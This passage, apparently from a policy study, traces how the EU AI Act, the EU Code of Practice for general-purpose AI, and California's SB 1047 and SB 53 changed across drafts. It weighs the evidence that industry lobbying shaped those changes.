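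Spain, which chaired the Council in late 2023, proposed stricter rules for highly capable foundation models on October 17, more than three weeks before the three governments objected in November, so they did not invent the tiered approach either. They probably did weaken the duties that came with the tiers, since the other negotiators needed their votes and moved towards their position within days. The evidence that Mistral and Aleph Alpha changed the governments' minds is weaker, and there is little evidence that the two companies had more influence than the US companies. *Lobbying in the European Union's AI Act* (Padeiro, 2024), a master's thesis on five large US companies, cannot settle the comparison because it assumes that their lobbying had influence.

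### The Article 6(3) exemption

Under the Commission's proposal, any system with a use listed in Annex III was high-risk. Recruitment is on the list, so a provider of software that finds duplicate job applications would have had to meet every high-risk requirement. The Council and Parliament each added an exception to this rule, with different conditions.

Under the Council's version, the provider would be exempt from the requirements if the software's output was "purely accessory" to the hiring decision and therefore unlikely to cause a significant risk. The Commission would later define "purely accessory". Under Parliament's version, the software would be high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk of harm". A provider that thought its software posed no such risk would have to send a "reasoned notification" to a national authority, which would have three months to object.

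The adopted Article 6(3) treats listed systems as high-risk by default but exempts those that pose no significant risk and meet one of four conditions, such as performing "a narrow procedural task". The exemption exists because some listed systems do not materially influence decisions, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 53*. The provider itself judges whether its system is exempt, but it has to write down its assessment and register the system in an EU database before selling it, a duty the EU amended in 2026. Systems that profile people, for example by predicting an applicant's reliability, cannot use the exemption.

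The adopted text is weaker in scope than the Commission's proposal. It is also weaker than Parliament's text on outside verification, because the authority no longer reviews each claim to an exemption. It is stronger than Parliament's text on disclosure, because most exempt systems appear in a public database, and in scope, because systems that carry out profiling cannot be exempted.

OpenAI had asked for something similar, arguing in its white paper that software for drafting job descriptions, or exam questions that a person would then check, should not count as high-risk. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that a later exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". In November 2022 BusinessEurope (2022), the main European employers' federation, praised the Council's approach to classifying high-risk systems. The exemption therefore matches industry's wishes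 well, but this doesn't show that OpenAI caused it. Governments also wanted a narrower list. In 2022 comments published by the Council of the EU, one delegation supported clarifying the scope of Annex III while discussing an early version of the "purely accessory" wording. To test OpenAI's role, a researcher would have to establish whether that wording first appeared before or after the white paper.

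By the time the trilogue began, both the Council and Parliament had accepted some exemption, so the main dispute was over who would check it. A 2023 note by the Council of the EU describes a compromise that drew on both texts. Listed systems would be high-risk by default, and providers would judge for themselves whether an exception applied, using three criteria, one fewer than in the adopted text. Parliament's leading negotiators revised the classification rules in October despite a negative legal opinion, according to the headline of a Euractiv report that Wang cites. Corporate Europe Observatory presented self-assessment as a success for the large technology companies. The loss of Parliament's review by authorities is the part that most clearly suits those companies, but it happened in closed talks, and the Council had never proposed such a review.

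### Article 15 and technical standards

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure against attacks. Its wording changed less than the rules on general-purpose models did, and several of the changes made it stricter.

| Subject | Commission, 2021 | Adopted text, 2024 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors and faults | Systems "shall be resilient" | Systems "shall be as resilient as possible", and providers must take technical and organisational measures | Mixed |
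| Systems that learn from their own biased output | Providers must ensure that such outputs are "duly addressed" | They must also "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk | Stronger |
| Attacks | Measures to "prevent and control for" attacks, where appropriate | Measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" more kinds of attack, where appropriate | Stronger |
| Measuring accuracy and robustness | No provision | The Commission shall "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks | Slightly stronger, but no new duty for providers |

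The first row's phrase "as resilient as possible" came from Parliament's amendments, as did the longer list of attacks. The phrase may only acknowledge that no system is free of faults, but it also gives a provider more room to argue that it did what it could. Parliament was therefore not the stricter institution on every point. The Council reworked the second row's sentence early on and, in a January 2022 note, presented its change as a clarification (Council of the EU, 2022). Parliament also wanted providers to follow "the principle of security by design and by default", but the adopted article omits it.

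The proposal required high-risk AI systems to be accurate and robust "in the light of their intended purpose". The adopted Article 15 omits those words, but the deletion changes little because Article 8 still requires providers to take the intended purpose into account for all the high-risk requirements. An edit count would record the deletion anyway, and it would seem to make the duty stricter.

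Every version requires systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but none sets an error rate or a number of attacks a system must withstand. Even the clause on benchmarks only requires the Commission to encourage others to develop them (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). The article's practical content therefore depends largely on technical standards. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning one written at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal, its system is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

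The Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards in May 2023, before Parliament had adopted its position. National standards bodies send experts to the joint committee on AI, and many of those experts work for technology companies or consultancies. The work takes several years, and members' employers usually cover the expense, which large companies can afford more easily than consumer groups. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that the committees turn requirements such as fairness and human oversight into technical specifications without the democratic authorisation that a legislature has.

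Company engineers also know how to test AI systems, and the Commission can decline to list a standard it finds inadequate or write its own specifications. The arrangement is not evidence that AI companies weakened the Act during the negotiations, since it was already in the 2021 proposal and the EU has regulated products this way since the 1980s. Direction coding would show no change between drafts on this point, even though a committee's choice of test could matter more than all the edits in the table.

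That choice is also harder to trace than an amendment in Parliament, because the standards committees do not normally publish their working drafts or members' comments. The standards were also late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements, so Article 15 will now apply from December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list and from August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules.

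## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, 2024 to 2025

The EU used a code of practice to add detail to the AI Act's broad wording on general-purpose models before any technical standards existed. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show another way that it meets the Act's duties.

The first draft of the code came out on November 14, 2024, the second on December 19 and the third on March 11, 2025. The final text followed on July 10, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the Act's rules on general-purpose models applied from August 2, 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from 2026, or from 2027 for existing models.

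### Who wrote the code and who could comment

Thirteen experts wrote the code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. The experts included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. In the opening statement of *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and their colleagues write that the AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests.

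Companies, campaign groups, academics and others could apply to take part. They sent 427 submissions to an initial consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. In the feedback form for the first draft, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the EU AI Office asked them to rate each measure on a four-point scale, from "should be removed in its entirety" to "close to where it needs to be". They could write up to 2,000 characters per answer on transparency and copyright, but only 500 on systemic risk. Each organisation could respond once, within two weeks.

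The AI Office kept the responses confidential, so outsiders can read only those that participants published or someone leaked. The responses are the code's closest equivalent to the letters on US health reform that Amy McKay matched to senators' amendments.

Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The first was on October 23, 2024, before there was a draft, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In April 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and Germany's LobbyControl published an investigation of this access, based on interviews with insiders and leaked lobby papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that 15 US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the organisations on the reported invitation list.

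The other 350 or so organisations could attend only the working group meetings and plenaries. They submitted questions beforehand through an app and voted on each other's, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. They could not unmute themselves or write comments during the meetings. Insiders told the campaign groups that they never received the minutes of the provider workshops, despite a commitment to share them. Civil society groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights group, recalled the organisers saying that only minor changes were still possible.

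Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, objecting that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Both complaints have some basis. Developers were a small minority, since fewer than a tenth of the nearly 400 organisations received invitations to the provider workshops, but they had regular access to the drafters that the majority lacked. There was a practical reason to meet developers separately, since they would have to carry out the code. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaign groups that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society.

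The investigation also found that three organisations helping the AI Office run the process had links to model providers. The consultancy Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Intellera was owned by a partner of several US technology companies, and the think tank CEPS had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Insiders said the three reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters, which would have given them an opportunity to favour their clients. Corporate Europe Observatory reports no case in which they did so.

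### Four items through four versions

The table tracks the list of systemic risks, external evaluation, key performance indicators and the strength of verbs across versions of the Code. Each direction of change is relative to the previous version.

| Item | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must assess | Six, including large-scale discrimination | Slightly weaker: five, after a merger of two, and a narrower definition of discrimination | Weaker: four, without discrimination | Unchanged: the same four |
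| Other risks, such as those to privacy | Signatories "may" identify them | Stronger: signatories commit to considering them | Mixed: signatories must select foreseeable ones, but consult the list only "as appropriate" | Stronger: signatories must draw on a list that includes discrimination |
| External evaluation before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | Weaker: only for some risks | Mostly stronger: for all identified risks, with exceptions and a delayed start | Mixed: model evaluations only, but no delayed start |
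| Key performance indicators | Planned | Stronger: added to many measures | Weaker: removed | Unchanged: none |
| Verbs, for copyright in datasets from third parties | Carry out "copyright due diligence" | Largely unchanged | Weaker: "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | Weaker: no such measure |

*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* merged automated research into loss of human oversight, with little change in substance. It also excluded intentional misuse from the discrimination risk. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights group, had asked for a broader definition in its comments on the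 first draft, arguing that the words "large-scale" and "illegal" could leave small minorities unprotected. The drafters kept both words.

The first draft already separated compulsory risks from a weaker category that signatories "may" consider, although Corporate Europe Observatory writes that the second draft introduced this split. The second draft turned "may" into a commitment to consider the risks in the weaker category. The important change came in March, when *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* moved discrimination out of the compulsory list. A company then had to assess discrimination risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

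The final text partly reversed this. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) kept the four compulsory risks but required signatories to list other possible risks, drawing on examples such as discrimination, privacy, the environment and democratic processes. Signatories then have to analyse the list and decide which risks are systemic. A company therefore has to consider discrimination, but it can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of it.

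**External evaluation.** The first draft committed signatories to "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", as quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The second draft limited this to cases where the company could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or where it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. A company that searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor could rely on its own assessment.

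The drafters' explanation of this change is the best evidence of provider influence on the code. They wrote that providers "in particular" had objected to strict requirements because evaluators were still scarce, and had feared that the measure would become a form of pre-approval. Other participants wanted mandatory testing. The drafters presented the revision as a response to both sides, but apart from clearer qualifications for assessors, most of the changes they listed made the measure easier for providers. They did not name any companies.

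In March the drafters reversed course with a third draft that required outside assessments of every systemic risk a company identified, unless the model was derived from a safe model or was at least as safe as one already on the market. To count as equally safe, a model could not score higher than the existing model on relevant benchmarks or have additional capabilities. The drafters delayed the measure until November 2025 because some participants still worried about a shortage of evaluators.

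The third draft's rules on external assessment were mostly stricter than the second's, although Corporate Europe Observatory calls the third draft "severely watered down". The third draft also set deadlines of 2 to 15 days for first reports of serious incidents and required companies to keep incident records for 36 months instead of 12.

The final version requires outsiders to carry out model evaluations, which are only one part of a risk assessment. It also lets a company disregard minor capability gains that don't materially increase the risk when it judges whether a new model is as safe as an older one. However, it removes the delayed start and extends the suggested public call for evaluators from two weeks in the third draft to 20 business days.

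The second draft included key performance indicators, which were measurable signs that a company was keeping a commitment. One was that outside assessors should get access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request. The third draft removed all the indicators, and the drafters told participants not to expect them in the final code.

The drafters said they deleted indicators mainly because some were vulnerable to "specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet the indicator without serving its purpose, and because some participants had misread them as compulsory. The first reason is convincing for several indicators. One was that a company's assessments of its own safety framework should "yield a positive result", which would reward lenient assessments. The reason is less convincing for the 30-day limit, which is easy to check. The third draft promised researchers access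 and free credits but set no deadline. The drafters kept the content of some copyright indicators by moving it into the measures themselves, so less was lost than the number of deletions suggests.

Corporate Europe Observatory describes a general shift from obligations to encouragements between the second and third drafts, and the copyright section fits that description well. Companies had been expected to carry out due diligence on third-party datasets. The third draft instead required them to "make reasonable efforts" to find out whether the collectors had obeyed websites' instructions to crawlers. The first draft also said that companies with search engines "will take appropriate measures" to keep websites that blocked AI crawlers from becoming harder to find in search results. By the third draft, the code only encouraged them to do so. Google runs by far the largest search engine of any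 model provider, so this change comes close to microlegislation, regardless of who asked for it.

The pattern doesn't hold in the safety section. In the second draft, signatories "commit to having" outsiders assess some risks. In the third, they "shall ensure" that outsiders assess all identified risks, and in the final text they "will ensure" that outsiders carry out evaluations. The final text replaces "shall" with "will" throughout the safety chapter, and this doesn't change what a signatory has promised.

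The final copyright chapter no longer has a measure on third-party datasets, but it is stricter on pirate websites. It replaced "reasonable efforts" to avoid crawling them with a plain commitment to exclude those that European courts or authorities have identified. The final safety chapter restored a six-monthly review that the third draft had dropped as unnecessary work. The review covers only a company's most capable models and has exceptions, such as for models that have not changed.

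### The Google and Microsoft wording

Google and Microsoft sent confidential papers to EU governments about the second draft. Both argued that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should become an optional risk, and according to Corporate Europe Observatory they used identical wording. The third draft then moved discrimination from the compulsory list of risks to the optional one.

Identical wording is good evidence of coordination, as it is of copying between bills. Because the papers were confidential, one company could hardly have copied the other's unless someone shared it. Both companies may instead have worked from a shared text, perhaps written by a trade association. Some overlap would have occurred anyway because the name of the risk comes from the second draft, so the strength of the evidence depends on how much of the remaining wording matches.

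Coordination of this kind is ordinary lobbying, and the companies' opponents did it too. Civil society groups objected to the third draft in a joint letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, with the main difference being that their letter was public.

The match doesn't show that the request caused the change. The papers were addressed to governments, which did not write the code. The chairs met government representatives on the AI Board, so the request could have reached them that way, or the companies could have made it themselves in a workshop or survey response. No public record confirms either route. The identical wording appears in two lobby papers, so it adds no evidence of influence on the draft. The evidence would be stronger if the third draft had adopted the companies' own phrasing.

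The drafters gave a legal reason for the change, writing that they had focused the list on risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which is how the Act defines systemic risk. They considered some of the other risks serious, but thought that the Act's rules on AI systems and laws such as the GDPR dealt with them better. The argument is plausible, since a hiring tool built on a weak model can discriminate as much as one built on a powerful model. But the Act's definition had not changed since the same experts put discrimination on the list in November, so the definition alone can't explain why they removed discrimination in March.

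The drafters may simply have reached the question late. They warned in the second draft's opening statement that passages left unchanged might still change, because there might not have been time to address them. The AI Office also added a note to that draft suggesting that parts of the risk list might belong in its own guidelines, since the definition of systemic risk had to be the same for every provider, including those that did not sign the code.

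The drafters may also have shortened the list for political reasons. In February 2025, a week after Meta and Google criticised the code, Virkkunen promised that it would not create "any extra burden". The drafters might have responded to that message by cutting the list even if no company had mentioned discrimination. Industry pressure could still have played a part by influencing the Commission, but the shared passage would not be evidence of it.

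Google and Microsoft therefore got what they wanted on this point, and they may well have influenced the result. The case for influence is weaker here than for the December change to external assessment, which the drafters themselves linked to providers' objections. The change also did not satisfy the whole industry. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and was reportedly on the list for the provider workshops, had criticised the compulsory risks since the first draft and still objected to them after discrimination was removed.

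### Objections from both sides

Rights groups criticized the third draft mainly for making the assessment of risks to fundamental rights optional. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argued that the Act clearly meant to cover these risks, because its definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. This is a good argument, because the third draft required a company to report such a breach within 15 days but might never have required it to check beforehand whether its model was likely to cause one.

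The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in three of the working groups, complained that the draft also weakened transparency. *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, published by Tech Policy Press, pointed out that the optional list now included child sexual abuse material and risks to democratic processes as well as discrimination. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed "great concern" to Virkkunen. Reporters Without Borders left the process, while other groups stayed because they feared the code would become weaker without them.

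The final text then gave discrimination and the other optional risks a firmer place in the assessment. The order of events is consistent with the rights groups and legislators having influenced the drafters, and with Google and Microsoft having influenced them in March, but it proves neither. The rights groups got only part of what they wanted, since discrimination did not return to the compulsory list.

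Companies complained that the code went beyond the Act. In a confidential paper on the second draft, Meta called it "regulatory overreach", and Google and Microsoft made similar objections. They had a reasonable case on external assessment. The Act's binding articles do not require providers to hire outside evaluators, and its recitals mention independent testing only as something to use "as appropriate". The drafters replied that their measure followed from the recital, which is one possible reading.

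The drafters accepted the complaint on some other points. The second draft had required companies to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions. The third required this only where publication was necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, a change the drafters made "to better align with the AI Act". They also dropped a measure on documenting the number of users because the Act did not require it.

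Objections continued after these concessions. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, welcomed several improvements but argued that parts of the code still went beyond the Act. It proposed that the code encourage external assessment instead of requiring it. The drafters kept the requirement in the final text but narrowed it. In a paper for the Swedish government, BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, was more concerned about copyright, which it called the "make or break" chapter.

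Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral eventually signed the code, according to *MÖVE* (2026), a study that compares language models for use in the German public sector. Meta refused. xAI signed only the safety chapter and rejected those on transparency and copyright, which suggests that it did not consider the safety commitments the heaviest burden. This fits what a member of an AI governance group told Corporate Europe Observatory, that the industry had resisted external evaluation but had fought much harder over copyright. Some companies had threatened not to sign, and these threats may have influenced the wording independently of the companies' arguments.

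## California's frontier AI bills, SB 1047 and SB 53

Scott Wiener's two California bills on the most powerful AI models, SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025, have an unusually good public record. Outsiders can often read the industry's objections, whereas the drafters of the EU code did not name the "providers" whose objections led them to ease measures. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* links to every version of SB 1047, including six from between early June and early September 2024. The public can also read the committee analyses and two letters from Anthropic on SB 1047, one from before the main amendments and one from after.

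Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. A committee made each bill stricter in early summer, and later amendments removed or softened many of its provisions.

### How a committee strengthened SB 1047

Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) led a coalition of trade associations against it. The bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations in training, roughly ten times the computing power used for any model at the time. It would have required developers to write a safety and security protocol, be able to shut a model down, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

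The analysis for the June 18 hearing by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) describes the amendments that did most to strengthen the bill. One concerned the "limited duty exemption", which let developers avoid most of the rules by certifying that a model had no hazardous capabilities, but they had to decide this before training it. CalChamber called this a catch-22, because a developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet. The committee's staff quoted the complaint, agreed with it and removed the exemption altogether, so every developer of a covered model would have to assess its risks.

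CalChamber's argument probably affected the text, but the result was a stricter rule, and CalChamber presumably wanted a working exemption. A researcher who recorded only that the committee acted on the complaint would count this as a success for industry.

The committee also made these changes:

- **Audits.** The bill had offered an optional scheme for accrediting auditors. From 2028, developers would need a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model.
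- **Dangerous models.** The bill told developers to "refrain from" releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The staff looked up "refrain" in a dictionary and worried that it only required developers to try. The amended bill said they "shall not" release one.
- **Copies.** A developer could have copied its own model onto other machines and treated the copy as an exempt "derivative". The committee closed this loophole.
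- **Shutdown.** Developers no longer had to be able to shut down copies outside their control. This weakened the duty and answered another complaint from CalChamber and from open-source developers.
- **Oversight.** A new five-member board would supervise the Frontier Model Division, the agency that the bill created. From 2027 the division could change the computing threshold, but not the $100 million one.

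Legislators and their staff are the most likely source of most of these changes. The committee's analysis gives the old wording, the problem and the new wording. It mentions no outside group in connection with the dictionary point or the copying loophole, though a sponsor may have raised those two issues privately.

### The August 2024 amendments

On August 15 SB 1047 came out of the Assembly Appropriations Committee with many amendments. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes each one. Calvin wrote it as a lawyer for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. He had an interest in presenting concessions as clarifications, so his descriptions of what changed are more useful than his judgements of how much the changes mattered.

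Four of the changes weakened the bill. The first replaced the standard of care, which had required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon. The new standard was "reasonable care", the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Courts already use this standard in ordinary negligence cases, so the bill now added less to existing law. However, it required courts to consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, which would have made the standard easier to apply to AI.

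The second change limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so a developer could not be fined for a poor protocol alone. The third removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications of compliance, although existing law on false documents still applied. The fourth abolished the Frontier Model Division. Its three main tasks (adjusting the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors) went to the existing Government Operations Agency, and the supervising board grew from five members to nine.

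Other August changes made the bill stricter. The earlier version required developers to send their protocols and audit reports only to the division, but now they had to publish redacted versions. The rules for auditors became binding, and auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings could be fined. The amendments also narrowed an exemption for harms involving publicly accessible information, so that it covered only information an ordinary person could reasonably find. Harm from a bioweapon recipe that a model pieced together from obscure virology papers, for example, would not be exempt.

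In June, the audits were a condition of release. By August, developers had to undergo them but did not have to adopt the auditor's recommendations, as Anthropic noted in its second letter. The change made the audits a weaker barrier to release, but outsiders would have learned more from the published reports.

### What Anthropic asked for and got

On July 23, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, that it would support the bill if the legislature made all the changes the company proposed. Its main proposal was to replace "pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence. Companies would have to publish a safety protocol and be honest about it, but the state would not decide what the protocol contained. If a company's poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, that company would share liability.

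The table compares the letter's 15 requests with the amended bill. It draws on Calvin's overview, Anthropic's August letter and the final wording.

| Request in July | Met? | Amended bill |
|---|---|---|
| Before any harm, enforce only the duty to have and follow a protocol, honesty about it, and action on imminent catastrophic risks | Partly | Fines require harm or an imminent threat, but the Attorney General can seek a court order to enforce any provision |
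| Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging "reasonable care" | Fully | It is one of the listed factors |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Partly | The division goes, but another agency gets its main powers |
| Drop the duty to offer uniform prices for models and computing | Fully | The duty goes |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | No | The checks stay |
| Protect whistleblowers only when they report false statements or breaches of a protocol | No | Protection stays broader |
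| Expect less precise and reproducible testing plans | Partly | Developers record specific tests before release, not before training |
| Let outsiders test a model before the developer has finished its own tests | Fully | The pre-release duties exempt use for training or evaluation |
| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Fully | The perjury clause goes, and the bill creates no new criminal liability |
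| Exclude US military operations from "critical harm" and drop the catch-all for other grave harms | No | The definition gains no military exclusion and keeps the catch-all |
| Have companies publish redacted protocols instead of filing them with the state | Partly | Companies publish them but also send them to the Attorney General |
| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | Partly | Contractors stay protected, but their firms have fewer duties |
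| Treat a fine-tuned (further trained) model as new only if the extra training cost $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Partly | The $10 million minimum appears, but not the 10% alternative |
| Replace deletion of a dangerous model with secure storage | Partly | The bill stops naming deletion as a remedy but doesn't mention secure storage |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours | No | The limit stays at 72 hours |

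By this count, the amendments met four requests fully, seven partly and four not at all. Anthropic (2024) reached a similar verdict in an August 21 letter to Newsom, describing the new text as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The company was most worried about the remaining pre-harm enforcement, including the new agency's power to set binding rules for auditors.

These matches vary a good deal as evidence of influence. The $10 million minimum for fine-tuning is fairly strong evidence, because the figure is specific and appeared in the bill three weeks after the letter. The request about the protocol's quality is weaker evidence, because an earlier version of the bill already contained much of the idea. The June text required the Frontier Model Division to draft jury instructions covering how rigorous a developer's protocol was and how it compared with those of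 similar companies. Anthropic didn't introduce this test, though it may have helped move it into the main liability rule.

Others had also asked for several of the changes. In June, CalChamber had complained about criminal liability. Calvin says uniform pricing was dropped because of feedback from both startups and larger companies, and the division was dropped because stakeholders worried about bureaucracy. Anthropic's letter may have decided these points, but the record doesn't show that it did.

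One of Anthropic's requests made the bill stricter. The company wanted developers to publish their protocols, which would otherwise have gone only to a state agency, and the August amendments required them to do so. Researchers would miss this kind of request if they assumed that companies always want weaker rules.

The amendments did not end the opposition. Anthropic now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said it was not certain. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged a veto the next day, saying the requirements were premature and duplicated federal efforts. Eight California Democrats in Congress also wrote to Newsom about the bill, according to a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats. Some supporters had little room for compromise, since Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) had described the bill as "the bare minimum for effective regulation"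 a week before the amendments.

### The veto and the governor's working group

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on August 28 and the Senate on August 29 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024). Newsom vetoed it a month later. A comparison of drafts would not show that every provision was lost, because the veto didn't change the text.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which "could give the public a false sense of security". He argued that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. CalChamber had similarly objected in June that the bill "regulates AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications". But Newsom rejected one of the U.S. Chamber's main arguments, writing that "a California-only approach may well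 be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

The bill's opponents therefore got the outcome they wanted, and the governor shared some of their reasoning. This is good evidence of preference attainment but weaker evidence of influence, because Newsom also had advice from his own agencies and from members of his party, and could have reached the same view without industry.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose a better framework. Its leaders were the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Their final report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency from developers, reporting of serious incidents, whistleblower protections and third-party risk assessments. It did not endorse any bill.

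Wiener based SB 53 on this report. The Senate had approved the bill 37 to 0 in May, when it dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Assembly amendments added the duties to publish safety protocols and report incidents on July 8, so the unanimous vote is weak evidence of senators' views on those duties.

Both sides then cited the report. Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, matched four parts of SB 53 to the report's recommendations. CalChamber and its allies quoted the report's warning against thresholds based on a developer's size, along with a passage from Newsom's veto message. Legislators, safety groups and trade associations were all working from the report and the veto message, so wording shared between the two sides' letters and later drafts is hard to interpret.

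### The July 2025 amendments to SB 53

At the July 16 hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection again made Wiener's bill stricter. Its best-known addition was an annual audit starting in 2030. Auditors would have checked compliance and reported any parts of a developer's protocol that were too vague to check. Developers would have had to give auditors all the materials they reasonably needed, and a summary of each audit would have gone to the Attorney General within 30 days.

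The other additions have attracted less attention:

- Developers had to publish the thresholds they used to decide that a model was dangerous, and say what they would do if a model reached one. The first time it did, they had to tell the Attorney General.
- Incidents that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury had to reach the authorities within 24 hours. Other incidents kept the 15-day limit.
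- A "catastrophic risk" now began at 50 deaths or serious injuries instead of 100.
- Developers had to say whether they could promptly shut down the models they controlled, though they did not need to have that ability.
- The ban on false statements now covered what a developer said about following its own protocol.

The same amendments also added the $100 million revenue floor, which weakened the bill's scope.

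The committee's staff cited the working group's report in support of the audits and noted that a New York bill, the RAISE Act, also required them. They also answered the objection that there were too few qualified auditors, arguing that a 2030 deadline would give the market time to grow. The same committee had made audits compulsory in SB 1047 a year earlier, so its members and staff probably drove the change. Wiener may have welcomed it, since his previous bill had contained audits, but the version of SB 53 he brought to the committee did not.

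### The thirteen changes in September

In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed thirteen changes as concessions to the opposition. The table codes each change and compares it with the letter that CalChamber and its allies had sent in July.

| Change | Direction | What the July letter had asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Annual audits go | Weaker | Nothing, as the draft did not yet contain audits |
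| Revenue floor rises from $100 million to $500 million | Weaker | The opposite: no thresholds based on company size |
| Models below the computing threshold are exempt | Weaker | Similar: a focus on frontier models, but chosen by risk |
| The Attorney General can no longer redefine who is covered, and a state department advises the Legislature instead | Unclear | The same: no such power for the Attorney General |
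| Definitions become narrower, and "dangerous capabilities" merges into "catastrophic risk" | Weaker | The same: fewer overlapping terms, with a narrower meaning |
| New exemptions cover public information, lost share value and lawful federal activity | Weaker | The first and third of these |
| Safety frameworks need less detail, and smaller developers publish only a short report | Mixed | Less detail, and use of existing model cards |
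| Some incidents count only if they cause harm | Weaker | Similar: no "vague triggers" for reporting |
| False statements made reasonably and in good faith are allowed | Weaker | More: a ban only on intentional or reckless statements |
| The maximum penalty falls from $10 million to $1 million | Mixed | No particular amount, but 60 days to correct violations |
| Contractors lose whistleblower protection | Weaker | Less: contractors should not count as "employees" |
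| Cities and counties cannot regulate frontier models | Weaker, for local rules | Nothing |
| Assessments of models in internal use are no longer public | Weaker | Similar: less detail and more confidentiality |

Ten of the thirteen changes weakened the rules, two had mixed effects, and one is hard to classify. That one removed a power the Attorney General could have used to cover either more or fewer developers, so it made the bill less adaptable but not clearly weaker.

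Nine of the changes moved at least some way towards the July letter, and some matched specific points in it. One complaint in the letter was that merely helping with a cyberattack counted as a dangerous capability, although ordinary software can do that. The September definition covered only attacks that a model carried out without meaningful human oversight, so a model that helped a human hacker cause a billion dollars of damage would no longer qualify on that ground. The letter also pointed out that the bill referred to both a "single incident" and a "scheme, or course of conduct", and the new text kept only the single incident.

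This is better evidence of influence than the EU code offers in most cases. The trade associations made specific requests, the text then changed in the same direction, and the committee's staff linked the changes to the opposition. In September the associations thanked Wiener for the improvements. However, the legislators could have taken the wording of some items from SB 1047. That bill already had an exemption for publicly accessible information, and Anthropic had asked for one covering lawful military operations.

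The governor's role also makes industry's influence harder to trace. Wiener credited talks with both stakeholders and the administration, and he needed Newsom's signature after Newsom vetoed the previous bill. Wiener may have made some of the amendments industry requested because the governor wanted them. Industry could still have influenced the bill through the governor, and the committee's analysis would look the same.

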